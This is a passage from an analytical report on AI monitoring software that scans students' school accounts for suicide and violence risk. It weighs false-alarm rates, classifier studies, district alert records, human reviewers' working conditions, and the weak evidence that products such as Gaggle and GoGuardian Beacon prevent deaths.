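| 1% | 88.0% | 96.9% | 99.6% | about 1% |
| 4% | 94.1% | 98.0% | 99.9% | about 0.3% |

The language model is clearly better, because it catches about as many alarming responses when staff read one in 1,000 responses as the recurrent network does when they read one in 50. But even a perfect model would have a precision of only 12 percent at that setting, because staff would read 1,000 of every million responses and only about 120 of the million are alarming. The sensitivity figures may also be somewhat too high, since the test used alarming responses that people had already found.

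Two design choices affect false alarms. First, alarming responses made up about 2 percent of the training data, more than 100 times their real frequency, because a model cannot learn to detect them from too few examples. A model trained this way tends to give scores that are too high to use as probabilities, so Cambium sets its cut-off using a million typical responses. Second, the software splits long answers into segments of 256 word pieces and keeps the highest score. This helps it detect a cry for help that takes up only two sentences of an essay. But it also gives a long piece of fiction more chances to set off the detector, and a segment that describes a gunshot may not include the line that makes clear it is a story.

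### Jokes, homework and song lyrics

*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how teenagers write about suicide in private. With the participants' consent, an app recorded what they typed on their own phones. The researchers built a word list for teenage slang, including "kms" for "kill myself" and the deliberate misspelling "sewerslidal", and ran it on the entries of a group at raised risk of suicide. Staff then read all 8,247 flagged entries.

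Only 53 percent of the flagged entries had anything to do with suicide. Of those, about 20 percent were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms". Others concerned video games, dead celebrities, the series *13 Reasons Why*, Romeo, or the teenagers' own poems and lyrics. The researchers estimated that 14.5 percent of the suicide-related entries expressed a sincere, current, first-person wish or attempt to die. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that about 8 percent of all flagged entries were the kind a school would most want to find, even though these teenagers were at high risk.

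A joke, a quotation and a confession can use the same words. Telling them apart usually requires context from outside the text, such as the assignment, the friendship or the song the student is copying out. The app recorded only what each participant typed, not the replies, and the coders said that even serious statements were hard to interpret without more context. Better reading might help with "missed the bus kms", but a reader can't tell whether "kms" alone is serious. Joking about suicide was no more common among teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour than among those without one, so the jokes were poor evidence of risk.

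Schoolwork also triggers false alarms. Former Gaggle moderators told Keierleber that the software routinely flagged papers on *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *The Catcher in the Rye*.

The number of alarms also depends on how the danger is defined. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) used a language model to label speech in clips taken mostly from films, web videos and news. When the definition of "threat" included giving orders, the model marked 715 lines, many of them ordinary film dialogue. When the researchers limited the definition to threats of violence, it marked 129.

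Irony can also hide real distress. *FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) tested three moderation tools, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, on 1,049 memes collected from a Reddit forum for suicide memes. The tools flagged between 14 and 30 percent of the memes that human annotators had judged to express no suicidal thought or act. They also failed to flag as self-harm between 34 and 57 percent of the memes about suicide attempts. Microsoft's tool tended to give lower scores to memes that used metaphor or irony than to equally severe memes that did not. Software trained to discount jokes would therefore avoid some false alarms but miss some students whose jokes express real distress.

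### How well do language models do?

A detector can score well in a published test and still produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* compared a combination of five OpenAI models with the judgement of five clinicians on invented journal entries. The combination had 94 percent sensitivity and 91 percent specificity, so it wrongly flagged 9 percent of the entries that needed no intervention. In the district of 20,000, a detector with those rates would find 19 of the 20 students in danger and flag about 1,800 others, so only about 1 percent of the flagged students would be in danger.

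Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried to reduce false positives by asking a model the same question many times. Their system stops when one answer is clearly ahead and escalates the case if none is. On 161 chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm, the false positive rate fell from 15.9 percent with a single query to 9.5 percent, though with so small a sample, chance could explain the difference. Both methods missed about 28 percent of the unsafe responses.

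In a test on 250 Reddit posts, the system wrongly flagged about 23 percent of posts from forums on depression, anxiety and similar problems, and missed 10 percent of posts from a forum for people considering suicide. Ordinary schoolwork should produce fewer false alarms than posts about depression. The labels were rough, because Karnam and Joshi counted every post in the suicide forum as unsafe. Of the five posts the system missed, two denied any suicidal intent and one came from someone asking how to help another person.

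Bloom and colleagues' test comes closest to the conditions a flagging system would work in, because it used everyday text in which suicide came up at its natural rate. Staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 teenagers and found that 0.44 percent concerned suicide. The researchers' word list and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model to which they gave a few examples, each caught 86 percent of those entries. Of the entries each flagged, 57 percent concerned suicide for the word list and 36 percent for GPT-4o mini. These figures imply that the word list wrongly flagged roughly 0.3 percent of harmless entries and GPT-4o mini roughly 0.7 percent. GPT-4o mini therefore raised more false flags than true ones, even though it was right about more than 99 percent of harmless entries.

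When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to pick out the sincere, current, first-person statements from the entries that the word list had flagged, it found 65 percent of them, and 34 percent of the entries it picked were correct. A newer model, or one trained on teenagers' messages, might do considerably better. The word list had the advantage of being built for this kind of text, but it performed much worse in a younger, lower-risk group, where only 0.06 percent of entries concerned suicide.

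Training on the right material seems to matter. In *YouthSafe* (2025), general moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta each missed more than 84 percent of the examples of self-harm, grooming and mental health risks in a collection of young people's chats with AI. A model trained for young users missed 12 percent. But most of the general tools use different categories of harm, so the test could not properly compare false alarm rates within each category.

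Research on threats of violence is more limited. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) found only a few earlier studies of automated detection of life-threatening language, some of them on Urdu.

Of these tests, only Cambium's covers a product sold to schools. In January 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics told schools there was too little data to know how well such tools identify students at risk of suicide.

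### The Bark study

The closest thing to a published study of a commercial school product came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Bark, whose software then covered more than five million children. In *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) examined whether students who triggered a severe alert about suicide or self-harm had earlier behaved differently online from other students. Several of the researchers worked for Bark.

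The researchers used a case-control design, which compares people who have an outcome with similar people who do not. The cases were 227 students with a severe alert, meaning that Bark's software had detected a statement about an imminent or recent suicide attempt or self-harm and the company's reviewers had confirmed it. The researchers matched each case with five students (1,135 in all) who attended the same school, had been monitored since the same day and used their accounts about as much. They then counted earlier alerts of eight kinds, including bullying, drugs, profanity and depression.

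All eight kinds of content were associated with a later severe alert. Depression had the strongest association, with an odds ratio of 1.82. The researchers measured each kind of content on a logarithmic scale, so the odds of a severe alert were 82 percent higher when the odds of an online activity being about depression were about 2.7 times as high. With all eight in the same model, only depression (1.39), profanity (1.35) and sexual content (1.19) still had a clear independent association.

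Compared with students who had none of the eight kinds of alert, those with one kind had about four times the odds of a severe alert, and those with five or more had 78.64 times the odds. The last estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 34 to 180, but even the lower bound is a strong association.

The odds ratio of 78.64 compares two groups of students. It does not give the risk in either group or measure how often Bark is right. If one in 10,000 students with none of the eight kinds went on to have a severe alert, the ratio would imply a risk of about 0.8 percent among students with five or more, and a school that acted on that pattern would be wrong more than 99 percent of the time. The actual risk cannot be calculated from the study because the researchers chose five controls for every case, which fixed the share of students with a severe alert at one in six.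 Spittal and colleagues warn that fixing the share this way makes predictions in case-control studies look better than they are.

The outcome was also a Bark alert. The researchers acknowledged that they had no hospital records, so they could not check whether the 227 students were in danger, or whether some controls were in danger but had written nothing. Bark's models produced both the earlier alerts and the severe ones, so a student who wrote a lot of dark fiction might have set off both, although the human check should have removed some of those cases.

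The paper gives an accuracy of "above 95%" for severe alerts, but it does not define accuracy or report the test behind the number. The result is impressive if accuracy means precision, but if it means the share of all items that Bark classified correctly, software that never sent an alert would score higher.

### The people who check the flags

Vendors present human review as the answer to false alarms, and the arithmetic supports them as long as the reviewers are good. *Unlocking Student Safety* (McIntosh-Goldman, 2025), a post on Gaggle's blog, reports that the company's reviewers sent alerts for less than 3 percent of what its AI flagged that school year. The reviewers in the 20,000-student example pass on 25 percent. In Lawrence, Kansas, school officials judged almost two-thirds of the Gaggle alerts they received to be non-issues (Fortune, 2025). If Gaggle's figure and Lawrence's both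 held in one district, fewer than about one in 100 of the AI's flags would lead to an alert the school considered a real issue.

Companies describe their reviewers as experienced. Lightspeed Systems says its specialists have worked in education, law enforcement, investigation or mental health and have special training in threat assessment. In *The Human Side of Gaggle*, Blackwell (2020) wrote that she was a licensed English teacher and that many of the company's other safety representatives had also worked in education. Gaggle told the senators that its review supervisors had been analysing content there for five years on average.

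The contractors who did most of Gaggle's first-round review told Keierleber that their training consisted of a slideshow and an online quiz, and one called it "a joke". Megan Waskiewicz, who worked there for about a year, reviewed students' files on her laptop in the bleachers during her child's basketball games. She admitted to "half-assing it" because the pay was poor and she spent her shifts clicking through one item after another. Another contractor quit because the explicit images he reviewed kept him from sleeping. Gaggle offered its employees group therapy twice a month, but contractors got no health benefits.

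Gaggle's founder, Jeff Patterson, replied that people who need more time to decide may not be right for the job, and that contractors keep the service affordable for districts with small budgets. Several former moderators believed they had protected children. Molly McElligott, an employee who had two weeks of training, once found a student's suicide note and said finding it made the day feel worth it.

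Time is probably the main constraint. At Gaggle's reported pace of 12 seconds an item, one person could review the 216 flags in the example in about 43 minutes. At ten minutes each, the same flags would take 36 hours. Reviewers would then have time to find out whether a passage came from a novel, but somebody would have to pay for the extra hours.

Improving accuracy can also reduce students' privacy. Gaggle's spokeswoman said that contractors see only "small snippets of text", though some contractors recalled long chat logs. A snippet protects the student's privacy but may leave out the line that explains the rest. Lightspeed's specialists can consult a student's web history, emails and chats before they assign a risk level. That should make them better at recognising a joke, but a false flag can then lead a stranger to read much more about a student's private life.

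Alongside, a wellness app for students, asks the student for context when its software detects a possible risk in a chat. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, the app asks whether it has understood correctly, and if the student says no, a member of the clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours. A student in danger can lie, though, and in an emergency a review within 24 hours could come too late. The method is also better suited to an app that students knowingly chat with than to software that scans their essays in the background.

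### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alarms tend to pay less attention to the next alert, a problem known as alert fatigue. Karnam and Joshi cite research on it from medicine, where software interrupts doctors with warnings. Lightspeed says that school staff who expect irrelevant alerts also respond more slowly to urgent ones. The claim is plausible, although Lightspeed and Gaggle have an interest in it because both sell human review as the remedy.

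A school of 1,000 students in the example district would get about 11 unreviewed flags a month, and on average fewer than one would be correct. A counsellor could easily go a month without seeing a real case. If people reviewed the flags first, she would get two or three alerts a month, and roughly one in four would be correct.

*aipsy-judge* (2026), a test of language models that grade chatbot conversations, found that the models flagged more crises than a psychologist did. It defends this tendency by arguing that a false positive leads only to a second look. Like the cost formula, that argument treats each flag separately and leaves out the limited time people have for second looks.

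In the example, 16 true alerts reach the school each month without review, and about 14.4 do with it. If staff respond equally well in both cases, review means one or two fewer students get help each month. But without review, staff also receive about 160 more false alarms. If those cause them to overlook more than about one in ten of the real cases they would otherwise have acted on, the district helps more students by reviewing the flags first.

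## What district records show about alerts

Few American school districts have published a count of their alerts, and fewer have recorded how many were mistaken. Lurye's Associated Press story notes that vendors do not disclose their false alarm rates, so the public can learn a district's rate only if the district tracks it. Some agencies that have records will not release them. The sheriff's office in Polk County, Florida, refused a request for its Gaggle alerts, saying they were "active criminal intelligence information" (Lipton, *Gaggle alerts*, 2022).

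The most complete figures come from two of Gaggle's customers, the school districts in Lawrence, Kansas, and Vancouver, Washington, and from a study of the rival product GoGuardian.

### Lawrence's first weeks

The Lawrence school district switched on Gaggle districtwide on 20 November 2023. By mid-December the system had made 408 "detections", 188 of which had led to alerts. The district gave these numbers to the Lawrence Journal-World for its article *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*.

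Gaggle sorts what it finds into three levels. It records "violations", such as swearing, without sending an alert. "Questionable content" produces a non-urgent alert to the school's administrators. A "possible student situation" triggers an immediate phone call, text and email. About 95 percent of the 188 alerts were questionable content, and nine were possible student situations.

The district explained what "questionable content" means in September 2024, in its answer to Budington's records request, *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*. The category includes professional pornography and graphic stories, but also cyberbullying and references to suicide or self-harm without evidence of an imminent threat. A counsellor would want to hear about some of those, so the 95 percent is not a false alarm rate. Lawrence's figure is close to the national one. In Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025),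 94 percent of the 482,203 incidents sent to districts across the country in the 2024–25 school year were questionable content.

On 1 December, threatening language in a student's email account set off one of the early alerts, and Free State High School went into a brief lockdown. Officials then determined that nobody had made a threat. The district said the system had "worked as intended". That is fair if the system is only meant to detect alarming words, but it is less reassuring to the people who were in the building.

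The volume of alerts surprised the staff. G.R. Gordon-Ross, a software developer on the school board who had strongly supported the purchase, said many of them had expected alerts only rarely. Alerts arrived at all hours, and some went to mental health workers whom nobody had trained to use the system. A few concerned college essays in which students described their struggles. Kansas law requires a parent's consent before a school evaluates a student's mental health, so staff could do little about a flag for suicidal thoughts until they reached the family. The superintendent, Anthony Lewis, apologised to staff for the alerts outside working hours, but said that some alerts had probably saved students' lives.

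The district defended Gaggle's accuracy by comparing it with the district's old content filter, which was still running. Over the same weeks the filter produced 546,572 keyword hits, most of them false according to the district's spokesperson, Julie Boyle. The comparison somewhat favours Gaggle, because its software and staff had already discarded everything except the 188 alerts, while nobody had sorted the filter's hits. Still, a principal can read seven or eight alerts a day but not 20,000 keyword hits.

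### The photography class

Days after the launch, a security guard brought Opal Morris, a junior at Lawrence High School, to the office, where a row of her photography classmates were already sitting. Gaggle had flagged their assignments for nudity. The Budget, the school's student newspaper, reported that administrators called in almost the entire class, including a student who photographed only landscapes. All the students involved said their pictures contained no nudity. Morris's flagged photographs showed two girls' shoulders and were part of a project about the sexualisation of the female body.

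Gaggle had removed the pictures from the students' Google accounts and did not let the school see them, so the administrators could not use them to settle the matter. Morris had to describe every photograph in detail. Some students compared their accounts with backups to find the missing files, and according to Lurye, the backups showed that the alert was a false alarm.

Such images are hidden because Gaggle puts them in its most urgent category only if they appear to be pornography involving a minor, and a school would not want its staff sharing them. But hiding them also kept the photography teacher, who could have quickly explained the assignment, from correcting the mistake. Gaggle's reviewers are supposed to check images before the company contacts a school, so they either made the same error as the software or did not look carefully.

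The students later learned that Gaggle had "quarantined, not deleted" the images, according to *Gaggle & Free Press Rights*, a presentation to the district (Tell, Torkzaban and colleagues, 2024). They got the images back after months of pressure (*Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance*, The Lawrence Times, 2024). District officials said they had since adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts, though Lurye gives no figures on how much this helped. In July 2024 a board member, Yolanda Franklin, was still asking whether the district could "fine tune it so that every class that has a project is not flagged" (*School board renews AI surveillance software for $53,000*, The Budget, 2024).

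Gaggle could hold back messages as well as pictures. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board’s spyware renewal leaves student journalists’ concerns unresolved* describes a test in which student journalists found that an email to a teacher from a student in crisis never arrived because it contained the word "suicide". Gaggle diverted it to its own staff, who sent it to the school's administrators, and nobody told the student. An adult did find out, as intended, but a student who had chosen to confide in one teacher could easily have concluded that the teacher had ignored her.

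### Two-thirds "nonissues"

The best count of false alarms in any single district comes from the AP's analysis of data that Lawrence released after a records request. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts over ten months. School officials judged nearly 800 of them, almost two-thirds, to be nonissues. More than 200 of those nonissues, or about one in six of all alerts, came from homework.

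School officials, who are not clinicians, decided which alerts were "nonissues." The label could cover a misread photograph, a gloomy poem or a real worry that the parents already knew about. Officials can also be wrong, since a student who tells the principal she was joking may have been serious.

Not all of the other third involved children in danger, because Gaggle also sends alerts about bullying, drugs and pornography. Precision for threats to someone's life was probably well below one-third, unless officials wrongly dismissed many serious cases. Even that could be a respectable result, because screening for a danger this rare tends to produce many false positives.

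The pace of alerts had roughly halved since the launch, from seven or eight a day to about four. The new settings may explain part of the drop. The first weeks may also have included a backlog, because Gaggle scans stored files as well as new ones. Natasha Torkzaban, an editor of The Budget, was on the last day of her senior year when an administrator handed her something she had written as a freshman, which Gaggle had flagged.

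Officials defended the system mostly by talking about its most urgent alerts. In April 2024, Boyle said that Gaggle had found 31 imminent threats to students' well-being among more than 11 million items. In July, Lewis told the school board that Gaggle had flagged 260,000 items since the launch, that the district had acted on 1,000 of them, and that 28 were possible student situations. Officials have since spoken of dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

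A running total cannot fall from 31 to 28, so either someone reclassified a few cases or the two officials were counting slightly different things. The 260,000 is also hard to reconcile with the 408 detections in the first weeks. It probably includes everything the software flagged before Gaggle's staff reviewed it.

The bigger difficulty is what "imminent threat" means. The two totals are so close that Boyle's phrase was probably another name for Gaggle's category of possible student situations, which the district defined as items revealing an imminent threat. Gaggle's staff assign that category before anyone at the school has spoken to the student, and it includes pornography. The Budget reported that the photography class's pictures were put in that category, so some of the 31 imminent threats may have been photographs of shoulders.

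Other alerts in the category were presumably as serious as they sounded, and Lewis said repeatedly that the software had saved lives. In a press release for its twentieth anniversary, Gaggle said it had identified more than 2,400 possible critical situations involving suicide or self-harm, and that more than 600 of them, about a quarter, later proved to be serious threats. The true share could be higher, because schools do not always tell the company how a case turned out.

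Lawrence replaced Gaggle with a similar product from ManagedMethods in the summer of 2025, according to The Lawrence Times's *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment* (2026). A lawsuit by current and former students may yet produce more detailed counts. In that case, the district has identified nearly 27,000 records relevant to the students' requests, according to The Budget's *Lawrence USD 497 stamps public records confidential* (2026).

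### What reporters read in Vancouver

The Vancouver school district accidentally gave reporters access to the alerts themselves. Reporters from The Seattle Times and the AP had asked the district what type of content Gaggle flagged, and the records they received included links to Gaggle's screenshots that worked without a password. The reporters could open almost 3,500 documents with the students' names still on them, according to their joint investigation in The Hechinger Report.

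The district apologised. Gaggle now requires a login to open a screenshot after 72 hours. Until then, anyone with the link can open it, which the company says is necessary because emergency contacts often read alerts late at night on their phones.

More than 1,000 of Gaggle's flags were for suicide, and almost 800 were for violent threats. One student had asked a search engine, "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" Another had threatened suicide in an email to someone who did not return their love. The reporters judged many of the alerts serious and many others false alarms, including those about an essay on the importance of consent and a goofy chat between friends.

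They did not publish a percentage for either group, and one would have been hard to produce. One flagged document was an online diary in which a gay teenager wrote about wanting to be themselves and having homophobic parents. The student may well have needed support, but the diary does not show that they were in danger, and a phone call home could have made things worse.

Between October 2023 and October 2024, Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 Vancouver students, about 10 percent of the district's enrolment. This is the only strict flag rate available for a whole district. It does not seem unusual among Gaggle's customers, since the company's national total for 2024–25 works out to about eight incidents per 100 students, across the roughly six million it monitors.

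At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, the rate was about one student in four. Its students may be more troubled than others in the district, or they may just write more stories and personal essays. Bryn Foster, a sophomore there, had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. "I'm glad they're being safe about it," she said, "but I also think it can be a bit much."

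A counsellor in Vancouver, who spoke anonymously, reported getting three or four Gaggle alerts a month. In about half the cases the district contacts the parents immediately, and the counsellor said the family often had not known about the problem. This suggests the alerts were more useful than in Lawrence, but a call to parents shows only that the school took the alert seriously.

### GoGuardian's flags

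The Electronic Frontier Foundation's study of GoGuardian examined an earlier stage, the automatic flags before anyone at a school had reviewed them. For *GoGuardian*, Maass, Barnett and Kelley requested records from 27 districts in 2022 and 2023. Eight supplied data, and two more supplied part of it. When GoGuardian said it had revised its word list, the researchers asked again, and three districts sent full results.

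In six days in March 2023, GoGuardian flagged 9,387 website visits in Imperial Unified, a Californian district with about 4,400 students. More than 1,000 were Google searches for "unblocked" video games, meaning copies that get past a school's filter, and another 2,000 were visits to sites that host them. Students also set off flags by listening to Spotify (427 visits), looking for rhymes (46) and reading the website of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (44). A little over 100 searches were overtly about drugs, including some about the film *Cocaine Bear*, and the only direct reference to suicide was the title of a rap song.

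Most of these flags came from a plain word list. In the Lake Travis district in Texas, the word "colon" triggered flags on more than 900 visits in February and March 2023, including visits to pages about punctuation and biographies of Christopher Columbus, whose Spanish name is Cristóbal Colón. GoGuardian also searches text that the student never sees. It flagged a Walgreens pharmacy page because an image address in the page's code contained "hardcore". It also flagged an article on why the earth is not flat because of an angry argument in the readers' comments.

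GoGuardian offered a more selective feature called Smart Alerts, which sent an alert when its algorithm was at least 50 percent confident that a page was explicit. If those confidence levels were accurate, at least half the alerts should have been right. In the sample from Alvord, Texas, Maass and colleagues found only two pages with explicit content among dozens of alerts, so the algorithm was badly overconfident. The other alerts included a full-screen calculator and advice on how to stop sucking one's thumb. The feature correctly flagged a few searches about suicide.

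The company's separate suicide-prevention product, Beacon, did much better. Union County, Florida, supplied a couple of dozen Beacon alerts, and most were for searches obviously about suicide. In one of the mistaken alerts, Beacon reported active planning of a suicide because a student had looked up the crossword clue "Western necktie" and the puzzle site had suggested "noose".

These results are good evidence of how word lists fail, but weaker evidence of how often they do. EFF campaigns against student surveillance, and it has withheld the data to protect students, though it invites journalists and researchers to ask for access. It says most of the flagged sites were unobjectionable but gives no percentage from a random sample. Some of the flags were correct by the standards of a web filter. A student searching for unblocked games is trying to get around the school's rules, even if the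 search is no reason to worry about her safety. Flagging that search is a false positive only if the software is meant to detect danger.

### Comparing the counts

| District | What the number counts | Period | Number | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas (Gaggle) | Alerts | First weeks, late 2023 | 188 | The district |
| Lawrence, Kansas (Gaggle) | Alerts | Ten months | Over 1,200, almost two-thirds nonissues | AP analysis of district data |
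| Vancouver, Washington (Gaggle) | Students with at least one alert | One year, 2023–24 | Nearly 2,200 | The Seattle Times and AP |
| Owasso, Oklahoma (Gaggle) | Alerts | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | The Seattle Times and AP |
| Polk County, Florida (Gaggle) | Alerts to the school safety programme | Four years | Nearly 500 | Officers at school board meetings |
| Imperial, California (GoGuardian) | Flagged website visits | Six days in 2023 | 9,387 | EFF |

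Imperial's total is not comparable with any of the Gaggle figures because nobody had reviewed the flags. The closest match is the 546,572 keyword hits from Lawrence's old filter. It is also unclear whether GoGuardian counts its own alerts consistently. Imperial's students averaged one flag every three days, but the company told US senators that its main product had produced 4.6 alerts per student in all of 2020.

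Vancouver counted students with alerts, so a student with five alerts appears once, while Lawrence and Owasso counted each alert. Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 students and reported about 125 alerts a year. Vancouver has less than a quarter as many students but reported alerts about nearly 2,200 of them in one year. Student behaviour doesn't differ enough between the two districts to explain that gap. The Polk figure most likely covers only the alerts that reached the school safety programme, and other staff handled the rest.

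Owasso and Lawrence are the most alike. Owasso's figures are partly broken down by category, with 281 alerts about suicide and 168 about harassment, but its officials said they do not track measures of how well the technology works. Lawrence is the only district in the table with a published share of nonissues. There is no good reason to assume that its two-thirds share would hold in the other districts, because settings, reviewers and what officials consider a nonissue could all differ.

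Even one company's figures can be hard to reconcile. Gaggle's safety report says that people reviewed 8.7 million items in 2024–25, which led to the 482,203 incidents, or about 5.5 percent. The company's blog said that less than 3 percent of AI flags became alerts. The figures may differ because the software flags some items that no person reviews, or because the two sources cover different months.

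### Counsellors who welcome a mistaken alert

Several of the people who receive these alerts do not consider false alarms a waste of time. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at Skyview High School in Vancouver, said an alert gives her the chance "to meet with a student I maybe haven't met before and build that relationship". If a false positive can do a student some good, as she suggests, then under the cost formula it makes sense to send many more alerts.

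Meghan Feby, who counsels elementary school students in Delaware, takes a similar view of GoGuardian Beacon. It phoned her about a child who had searched "how to die" but turned out to be curious and in no distress. Other alerts came from song lyrics and something related to anime. About a third of the students at her school come from homes where English is not the first language, and she said they often type worrying phrases without meaning to. She told a reporter for Bend Bulletin's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* (2024) that she was still "really happy" about some cases where the software had let her step in.

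A counsellor in Neosho, Missouri, at first feared that GoGuardian's Beacon would only make work for an overloaded team. She recalled in the company's *Beacon's Role in Saving Lives in Neosho Schools* that it sent many alerts about children writing papers in the first week or so, which confirmed her fear. That page is marketing, but The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* also reports that a close call changed her mind.

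Students occasionally use the monitoring on purpose. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a trafficking victim wrote messages knowing that Gaggle would pass them to a staff member. Susan Enfield, the former superintendent, called it "that student's way of asking for help".

Pierce's argument is convincing when a counsellor makes the contact and the student finds her kind, but much less so when a security guard collects the student from class, as happened to Morris. Lawrence's student editors said that guards sometimes escorted students to the office over flagged work, and that many of the visits were over trivial things, such as having a copy of *Romeo and Juliet*.

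The argument also leaves out students who censor themselves and never trigger an alert. Zoe Reiland, who went to school in Owasso, said she was "too scared to be curious" once she found out about Gaggle. She stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period.

A counsellor who wants to meet more students could invite a few at random each week without software or reading anyone's diary. Pierce could reply that students who set off false alarms are more likely than average to need help, which is plausible for a sad diary entry but doubtful for an essay about consent. She might also say that counsellors have no time for random meetings, but the money spent on the software could help pay for more counsellors. Vancouver is paying Gaggle $328,036 for three school years, which the reporters put at roughly the cost of employing one more counsellor.

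## Whether the systems prevent suicide and violence

Some alerts help adults reach a child in time. Two weeks after the Neosho school district in Missouri started using GoGuardian Beacon, the company phoned Tracy Clements, then the district's director of counselling, about a student who had searched for how much Tylenol it takes to die. Clements couldn't reach the parents or the school's police officer, so she drove to the house. The girl answered the door and admitted she was about to kill herself. According to GoGuardian, a large bottle of Tylenol and a glass of water were on the kitchen table.

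Gaggle told the senators that an alert on a Friday evening in Keene, Texas, led a mother to her daughter just as the girl was about to swallow a bottle of pills. A *New York Times* story quoted in NextDraft's *Talking Out of School* describes a girl named Madi who had texted a friend that she planned to overdose. Software alerted her school's head counsellor, who contacted the police. Madi had taken about 15 pills by the time an officer reached her, and she went straight to hospital.

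Vendors supplied two of these accounts, but the details are specific, and the software probably does help sometimes. It is harder to tell whether it reduces the number of deaths. Someone else might have reached some of these students without it. Madi, for example, had told a friend. Rescue stories also leave out students whom the software missed or discouraged from writing anything.

### The GoGuardian Beacon study

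The best statistical case for any of these products is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint. It measured deaths, whereas the Bark study measured the company's own alerts. It compared youth suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 other counties. The rates were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4 percent lower in the Beacon counties, and the gap remained statistically significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

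The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the suicide rate falls from 10 to 9 per 100,000 in counties with the software and rises from 10 to 12 in counties without it. The first rate fell by 1 and the second rose by 2, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 3 per 100,000. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all the counties equally, such as a national rise in suicides. The result is the effect of the software only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the rates in both groups changed similarly before the software was introduced. This study had only two years of data from before the pandemic.

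GoGuardian (2025) announced the result in a blog post that does not name the researchers or a funder. The post refers to "researchers" as though they were outsiders, but its footnote begins "We analyzed county-level youth suicide data", so the company probably did at least some of the work.

The researchers wrote in their abstract that "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian made a bolder claim in its blog post, and by September 2025 it was listing the finding as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives". Its press release still cited a preprint with a different title. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a detailed critique since.

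### Could Beacon have caused the gap?

Districts choose whether to buy Beacon, and those that do may differ from their neighbours in ways that demographic data don't capture. Before Neosho adopted it, Clements had set up an anonymous tip line, depression screening and on-site therapy. A county full of districts like that might have had fewer suicides even without Beacon. Restricting the comparison to "sustained" use could increase this bias, because it may leave out districts that bought the software and later dropped it.

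The pandemic also fell between the before and after periods. Youth suicide tends to be more common when schools are in session, and districts reopened their classrooms at very different times in 2020 and 2021. If the Beacon counties taught online for longer, which is plausible for districts that had invested in laptops, that could account for part of the gap in 2021.

Chance is a smaller worry, though how small depends on the counties' populations. The national suicide rate for ages 10 to 24 was 11.0 per 100,000 in 2021, according to *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025). If the 65 counties had 20,000 young people each, that rate would mean about 286 deaths in two years. A 26.4 percent reduction would then be about 75 fewer deaths, too many to attribute to chance. With 5,000 young people in each county, it would be about 19 fewer than the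 expected 72, and chance would be a more plausible explanation. Averaging county rates without weighting them by population would add noise, since one death in a very small county can double or triple its rate.

The size of the effect is the strongest reason for doubt. Beacon can only help young people whose schools use it, so the countywide reduction equals the share covered multiplied by the reduction among those covered. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people, it would have to cut suicides among them by about 53 percent to lower the county's total by 26.4 percent. If it covered a quarter, even preventing every suicide among them would lower the total by only 25 percent.

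Even 53 percent would be extraordinary, because more than half of the young people who would otherwise have died would have had to reveal the danger on a school device or account, and the adults who got the alerts would have had to save them every time. If the study defined youth as ages 10 to 24, as national statistics often do, many of those at risk had already left school, so the effect on the rest would have to be even larger.

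For comparison, AJMC (2026) describes research linking the July 2022 launch of the national 988 crisis line to about 11 percent fewer suicides among young people. Beacon would have needed more than twice that effect across whole counties, including the people it didn't monitor. A real reduction of a few percent is quite possible, but a study of this size could easily miss it, because random variation alone would typically move the total of 286 expected deaths by about 6 percent.

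### Neosho before and after

GoGuardian also points to Neosho's own record, which was eight suicides in four years and then, after the district adopted Beacon, four years with none. The company describes the earlier rate as almost 30 times the national average. In a district of nearly 5,000 students, eight deaths in four years is about 40 per 100,000 a year, or nearly four times the national rate for ages 10 to 24. Schoolchildren alone have a lower rate, so the ratio against them would be higher, but it would reach 30 only if their national rate were 1.3 per 100,000.

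At the rate of 11 suicides per 100,000, a district of Neosho's size would go four years without a suicide about one time in nine. The fall from eight deaths to none is too large to be chance if the underlying risk stayed the same, but that risk can also fall without new software, as when a cluster of suicides ends.

The district's risk assessments are more informative because they involve more students. Staff carried out about 200 a year throughout, but the number of students they rated "High Risk" fell from almost 50 in the year before Beacon to fewer than 10 after three years. Clements thinks Beacon let her team reach students earlier, which would explain the drop. The therapy and the screening might also explain it, and The Pitch reports that she doesn't give the software full credit.

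### How vendors count the lives they save

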